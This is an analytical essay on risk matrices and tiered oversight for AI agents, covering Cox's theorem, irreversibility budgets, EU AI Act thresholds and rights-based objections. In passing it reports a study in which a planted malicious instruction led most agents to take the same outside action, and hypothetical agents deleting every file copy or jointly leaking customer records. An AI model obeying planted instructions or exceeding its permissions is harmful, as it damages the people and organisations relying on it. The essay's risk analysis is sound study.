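Redrawing the matrix doesn't solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions that Cox thinks a matrix should meet:

- Every risk in the top tier is larger than every risk in the bottom tier.
- A small rise in probability and severity can't move a risk straight from the bottom tier to the top.
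- Risks of equal size get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom tiers.

For a three-by-three matrix with three tiers, only one layout meets all three conditions. The bottom row and the left column are low, the top right cell is high, and the rest are medium. Risks of equal expected loss lie on a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight sides, so no layout can follow the curve exactly. Even the one permitted layout rates a risk with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 1 as low and a risk with 0.4 on both scales as medium, although the first has nearly twice the expected loss.

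That layout would also put the gravest harms in the lowest tier whenever they were unlikely enough. Few regulators would accept this, and Sunstein's arguments about catastrophe give them good reason to put more weight on severity than Cox's conditions do. Those conditions assume that expected loss is the right measure of risk.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that the tools are meant only for rough screening. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this with Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The matrix correctly separated moderate risks from low ones, and it made a ranking error only after the researchers added invented data points. But risks within the low tier differed by a factor of 1,000. The top tier can be just as broad, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), so it does little to help a reviewer decide which case to examine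 first.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should use a matrix to inform a decision, not to make it. This defence works for a team that uses a matrix to start a discussion, but it is much weaker for a rule that automatically uses the tier to determine whether a person must approve a decision.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) offers a remedy for some ranking errors in weather warnings. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and nothing worse. If a warning requires a 10% chance in any one category, only the second forecast triggers it, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. In the paper's method, forecasters instead estimate the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", and so on. The paper also provides a way to score the ratings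 against what happened. A company could score its ratings of agents' frequent errors this way, but it would have too few disasters to score its ratings of the worst errors.

A matrix can also rank a risk correctly and still lead to the wrong safeguard. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates AI systems by their influence on a decision and the consequences of an error, then uses the rating to choose between live supervision, prior approval and full human authority. It concludes that a self-driving car's collision avoidance needs human confirmation or direct human authority. Collision avoidance is a high-stakes function, but as with emergency braking, nobody has time to confirm the manoeuvre, and the matrix doesn't account for the time available.

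### Small harms that add up

Most tiers rate one decision at a time, so they can understate harm from volume. Suppose a shop's software makes 1,000 refund decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $50 per error. The expected loss is $500 a day. One large decision with a 0.1% chance of error and $100,000 at stake has an expected loss of $100. Under most frameworks, a person would approve the large decision but not the refunds, even though a day of refunds has five times the expected loss.

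That is still the right choice for prior approval. The expected loss on each refund is 50 cents, which is less than almost any human check would cost. On the large decision, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents an expected loss of $60. The refunds do justify work on the system as a whole. A repair that halved their error rate would save about $91,000 a year, and an audit of a few hundred refunds could show whether the repair was needed. The shop makes a mistake only if it treats "low tier" as meaning that nobody has to look at the refunds at all.

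Accumulation is more dangerous when each harm can be reversed on its own but the combined harm cannot. An agent that deletes one of three copies of a file has done nothing permanent, but the file is lost if the agent deletes all three. Harm can also build up across agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none could perform alone. If one agent can read customer records and another can send emails, the two can leak the records.

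Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents. Each action a gets a score ι(a) between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The agent keeps a running total:

total after t actions = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. A group of agents also has a shared limit. In Sahoo's example, each of eight drones has a limit of 5 and the group has a limit of 25, so the group may have to stop before every drone has reached its own limit.

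Because no action can score more than 1, a drone with a budget of 5 could transmit five weapon authorisations before the budget stopped it, though another of Sahoo's rules would limit it to reversible actions after the third authorisation. A budget can therefore supplement prior approval for the most serious actions but can't replace it.

The scores can be added only if they measure how much worse one harm is than another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends ranking harms, for example as minor, moderate or severe, because the distance between a psychological harm and a financial one may not be measurable. Ranks are sensible for sorting, but they can't be added. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard under which no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. If changing a permission scores 0.5 and publishing a customer database scores 1, a budget treats two permission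 changes as equal to one publication, which a ranking doesn't justify.

Expected losses, by contrast, can be added. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *CASEL* that the expected harm from a series of actions is the sum of each action's probability of failure times its consequence, even if the failures are connected. The shop's 1,000 refunds therefore have an expected loss of $500 a day whether or not their errors share a cause. But if a single fault makes every refund wrong on one day in 100, the $500 average is still correct but hides a loss of $50,000 on that day and none on the other 99.

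*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that would tolerate a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the combined losses averaged 2.4 times what the company would tolerate. With 1,000 agents, the losses were 48 times the tolerated amount.

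Mohammadi then charged each order to a shared account at 52% of its value, an estimate of the loss in a bad case after any recovery. The account blocked further orders once the charges reached $250,000, and losses stayed within that limit in all 300 runs.

This worked only while the charges were accurate. The company normally lost an average of 25% of an order's value. When the event that triggered the buying also made money harder to recover, the average loss rose to 75%, but the account still charged 52%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs because every charge was too low at the same time, not because the charges were added together. Mohammadi concludes that a simple sum suits agents that act rarely under human supervision, but not large groups that react to the same events.

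Such shared reactions seem common. Mohammadi analysed public test records and found that a malicious instruction planted in a shared resource led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

Scoring each step separately also fails when an AI deletes all three copies of a file one by one. If each deletion scores 0.1, the total is only 0.3, even though the file is permanently lost. *POLAR* avoids this by searching for a way to undo the whole sequence of actions, then reporting the accumulated loss and whether the sequence should be blocked.

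A budget also has drawbacks. In Mohammadi's simulation, it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and later orders had to wait for the next period. Zhang and colleagues found that a budget could even increase harm. They added one to software that already chose a check for each action in 20-step tasks. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with a serious error rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because a nearly exhausted budget forced checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

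The two simulations are compatible. A budget is useful across many agents or over long periods, when no individual check can detect the total. It adds little to a short task in which the software already assesses every step. In either case, someone has to decide whether to renew the budget, and a person who renews it out of habit protects no better than one who approves every command.

### Thresholds and self-classification

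Tiers turn small differences in risk into large differences in duties. In Canada, a system that scores 50% can make final decisions alone, but one that scores 51% can't. The 15% deduction for safeguards can move a system across that line. Under the EU AI Act, systems outside the regulated categories "remain mostly unregulated", according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

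Stricter rules for high-risk systems give organisations a reason to aim just below the high-risk threshold. If following those rules would cost a company $200,000, it gains by spending anything less than that to get its product into the lower tier. It might remove a dangerous feature, which is what the law should encourage, or it might just rewrite the product description. Rewording is easier where the criteria are vague. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the assessment to providers and deployers. Under Article 6(3), providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. It is unclear how often companies act on this incentive.

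Audits can make cheating unprofitable if fines are large enough. If a regulator inspects 5% of products and recognises every false classification, the fine must exceed $4 million before cheating costs more, on average, than the $200,000 it saves. If inspectors recognise only half, the fine must exceed $8 million. Few regulators could impose such fines on a small company. Regulators could instead concentrate inspections on products just below the line, where a false classification is most likely, and so deter cheating with smaller fines.

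Another reply is to put doubtful cases in a high tier until someone shows that they belong lower. Mohammadi's shared account charges any action it can't identify at the highest matching rate. Canada does the reverse, telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. A high default gives organisations a reason to find out which tier a case belongs in. It also sends reviewers more harmless cases, which makes the dangerous ones rarer in the queue and easier to miss. A high default therefore works best where an organisation can settle doubtful cases quickly.

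Software can avoid sharp lines between risk tiers by using a continuous scale. For each action, Zhang and colleagues' system compares the available safeguards, such as an automatic check, a trial run in a copy of the system or a person's approval. It chooses the safeguard for which the remaining loss plus the safeguard's cost is lowest. Zhang and colleagues tested this method against simpler rules in a simulation where every rule used the same amount of computing.

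| How the system chose which actions to check | Tasks with a serious error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Severity | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Chance × severity | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Lowest total of residual loss and cost | 7.0% | 8.7% |

The rule based only on the chance of failure did worst, as expected from the cost formula. The system's own rule allowed a slightly larger number of serious errors than the rule that multiplied chance by severity, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals. When the researchers allowed only automatic checks, with no trial runs or human approval, 15.5% of tasks had a serious error. Matching the safeguard to an action's reversibility therefore accounted for most of the benefit.

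The simulation assumes that human approval stops 96% of errors, far more than reviewers caught in most experiments. If reviewers caught fewer errors, the rules that rely most on approval would lose much of their advantage.

A continuous scale also needs a number for every probability and consequence. A company could lower each number slightly, and an inspector would find that harder to prove than a falsely claimed tier. Courts and regulators need to determine whether a duty applies, so continuous scales are better suited to software inside an organisation than to law. A law can still make its thresholds less abrupt by varying duties within a tier, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

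### General-purpose systems

The same AI assistant can draft a birthday message, rank job applicants and change a company's payroll. Laws that sort systems by intended use need a rule for which of these uses determines the assistant's risk tier.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its own materials. A provider might therefore avoid the high-risk rules by describing an agent as a general office assistant. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say it is unsettled whether such a description is enough to avoid the rules, or whether authorities may look at how people use the agent.

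The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would close much of this gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

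That high default could cover too much. The draft would also treat linked AI systems as one high-risk system if they served a high-risk use together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests the safety of agents, suggests that this reading could bring every general-purpose model into the high-risk category. The birthday message and the ranking of applicants would then fall in the same tier.

It is also unclear who must meet the duties. Suppose an employee asks a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. *Boiling the Frog* argues that the agent's provider is responsible, because a user's request can't change a system's intended purpose. But Gardhouse and colleagues describe a rule that could make the employer responsible instead. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.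 The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

The two positions are compatible if a casual request doesn't count as changing the purpose but building a recruitment tool does. Many cases fall in between, such as when a manager saves the request and runs it every Monday.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a deeper criticism, arguing that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and clearly separate people responsible for it, and that agents strain all three assumptions. Their main example is a small shop in Anthropic's office run by the company's model Claude. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s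 office it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but the example shows that a good record in one setting can be a misleading guide to the chance of error in another.

There is still a good case for sorting by use. Nannini and colleagues describe a customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds. Under the Act, this agent mainly has to meet transparency duties, but it can become high-risk without any change in its design if a company lets it influence credit or insurance decisions. Sorting by model would impose the same duties on both uses.

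The better remedy is to sort a second time, by action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes twelve classes of action for banks. Like Waghmare and Sufi's five, these classes take account of reversibility. The paper singles out changes to who has access to a system, because they can increase the harm an agent could do later. A bank can check the classes against the permissions it has given an agent, which are harder to disguise than a stated purpose.

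Purpose still matters, because an agent that confirms an interview and one that rejects an applicant both send an email.

### Rights that shouldn't be traded

Some critics reject weighing harms at all. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, rather than ask whether they should use it. She also argues that it handles hard-to-measure harms poorly, can present political choices as technical ones, and usually doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect. Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvégi, who have worked for the digital rights group Access Now, have argued that fundamental rights are not negotiable and apply whatever the level of risk.

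Suppose a benefits agency's software underpays 1,000 disabled claimants by $20 each and saves the agency $200,000 in staff time. The savings are ten times the $20,000 total harm, and each error is small and easy to repair. A framework based only on stakes and reversibility would probably put the software in a low-risk tier. But the claimants have a right not to be treated worse because of a disability, and the agency's savings don't cancel that right.

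The usual reply is that the law already allows most rights to be weighed against other aims. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may limit a right if the limit has a legal basis, respects the essence of the right, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Weighing harms is therefore compatible with taking rights seriously, and a government with limited reviewers must choose which cases they see first.

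This reply is correct, but a proportionality test is stricter than a cost-benefit comparison. If the agency could correct the underpayments for $30,000, the uncorrected software would fail the test because it isn't necessary, even though the repair costs more than the $20,000 of harm it prevents. The rights objection therefore succeeds against any framework in which a low tier means that people lose their basic protections. It is less convincing against tiers that only decide who gets additional safeguards.

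The AI Act partly addresses the objection by banning some practices instead of requiring providers to manage their risks. But for systems in its lowest tier, it only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, so people affected by those systems have to rely on other laws.

Critics of tiers propose several alternatives, starting with a right to contest a decision. People could use this right even if the system was put in the wrong tier, and it would let them correct errors that regulators never anticipated. But it has the usual limits of after-the-fact review, and few people would appeal when only $20 is at stake.

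Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. A company that must compensate people for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them whatever the agent's risk tier, and each lawsuit reveals something about where the agent fails. Liability works well for large, repairable losses with a clear cause, but less well for many small harms, unless the victims can sue together, and for losses larger than the company can pay.

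Flat minimum duties apply to every system that affects people. A law could require each system's operator to keep records, tell people that AI was involved and give them a way to have errors corrected. These duties would protect the underpaid claimants without anyone having to predict the harm. Companies would also gain less from misclassifying a product, because they would have to meet the duties even in the lowest tier. The duties have to be light because they would also burden harmless systems. A spam filter could meet them with a log and a folder where users can recover messages, but an agent that moves money would still need stricter safeguards.
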